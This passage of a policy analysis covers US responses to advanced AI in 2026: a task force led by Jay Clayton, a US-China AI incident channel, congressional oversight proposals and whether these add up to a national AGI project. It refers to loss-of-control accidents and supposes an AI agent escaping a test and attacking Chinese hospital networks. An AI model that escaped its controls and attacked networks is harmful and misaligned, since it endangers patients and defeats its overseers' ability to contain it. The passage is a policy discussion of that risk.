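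The charter limits how far the members can go. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the task force will leave the main responsibility for managing risk to the industry and look for ways to improve the government's response under existing legal powers. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubted that this would produce enforceable protections. Trahan complained that Congress had not authorized the task force, which is a reasonable concern because the next president could end it without anyone's approval.

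Clayton defended the emphasis on leading, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make the country better able to deal with the other risks. His argument is fairly convincing for misuse by foreign governments, because a country with better models can build better defenses. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because the summer's accidents happened at American companies that were already leading or close to it, and a bigger lead would not have prevented them.

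Clayton's appointment may also move more of the testing of advanced models into secretive intelligence agencies. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had wanted a larger role in evaluating these models.

### The dialogue with China

On September 25, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

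The incident channel treats loss of control as at least partly a shared problem. If an agent escaped from a test in California and started breaking into Chinese hospital networks, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might retaliate. With a working channel, someone in Washington could tell them within an hour that it was an accident and explain how to block the agent. The channel is close to the narrow dialogue Mark Beall asked Congress for in June 2025, but it lacks his condition that each side be able to verify what the other was doing.

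Neither government has to slow down, open a data center to inspectors or admit to an accident it would rather hide. The administration is willing to talk about accidents, but it remains hostile to anything more ambitious and still treats the pace of development as a competition. According to Mondaq, Kratsios told the UN Security Council two days before the announcement that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

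### A commission, a select panel or a joint committee

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several plans for turning these results into oversight, none settled by December 1.

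In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he wants one.

The joint committee has a precedent in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress created it in 1946, after the War Department had kept the atomic bomb secret from nearly all members. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. A joint committee on AI could do a lot with that power, but if it could only hold hearings, it would add little to those Congress already holds.

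Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary under Biden, proposes a commission instead. Its members would include congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers and independent experts, and it would deliver a first report in six months. She wants it to settle the government's role, developers' obligations to the public, who must share information with whom, and which agreements to seek abroad. Her model is the 9/11 Commission, much of whose advice became law. She wants Congress to require outside reviewers inside the labs and government safety reviews without waiting for the report.

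Baird is clearer than the others that loss of control is a shared problem. She writes that the United States needs agreements with China, which has "its own reasons for avoiding unconstrained AI and the loss of human control". She still wants America to keep its lead, but she doesn't treat winning the race as the answer to the danger. The 2024 commission on China had recommended a race without discussing control.

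A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House is closer to the middle. Its members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and they plan to act as a rapid response group when an AI system malfunctions. One of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who worried at the June 2025 hearing about AI that does its own research. Trahan is rewriting her FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, goes further. It wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, whereas none of Trump's measures makes deployment depend on safety.

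### Does this amount to a national AGI project?

The case that the government is moving toward a national AGI project rests on who is now involved. The director of national intelligence leads the policy, the Pentagon wants every new model within a month, the government is asking for access before release, and Hegseth has shown he is willing to threaten a company that refuses. Aschenbrenner predicted a partnership that would form suddenly after a scare, rather than outright nationalization. Several scares within a year led to an agreement between the president and six companies.

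A big project can also begin with a small committee. In 1939, three years before the Manhattan Project, Roosevelt first responded to the warnings about a German bomb by setting up an advisory committee on uranium. The head of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) led it, and it had $6,000 for materials. The task force could grow in the same way, because its charter allows Trump to extend its work or move its functions to a permanent agency.

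The stronger case is that the three measures mostly amount to new names and better coordination. None of them makes AGI a goal or funds its development. Congress has not yet settled funding for the Genesis Mission, the largest known federal science program in the area. The six companies remain competitors, and the charter leaves them in charge of managing the risks.

The administration's chip policy is even harder to reconcile with a crash program like the Manhattan Project, because it allows the sale of a key input to a rival. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments.

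The 1939 comparison is also limited. Roosevelt's committee had to find out whether a bomb was possible and whether the government should pay for the research. Under the reported charter, Clayton is to work out what role the government should play, on the assumption that private companies will build the systems.
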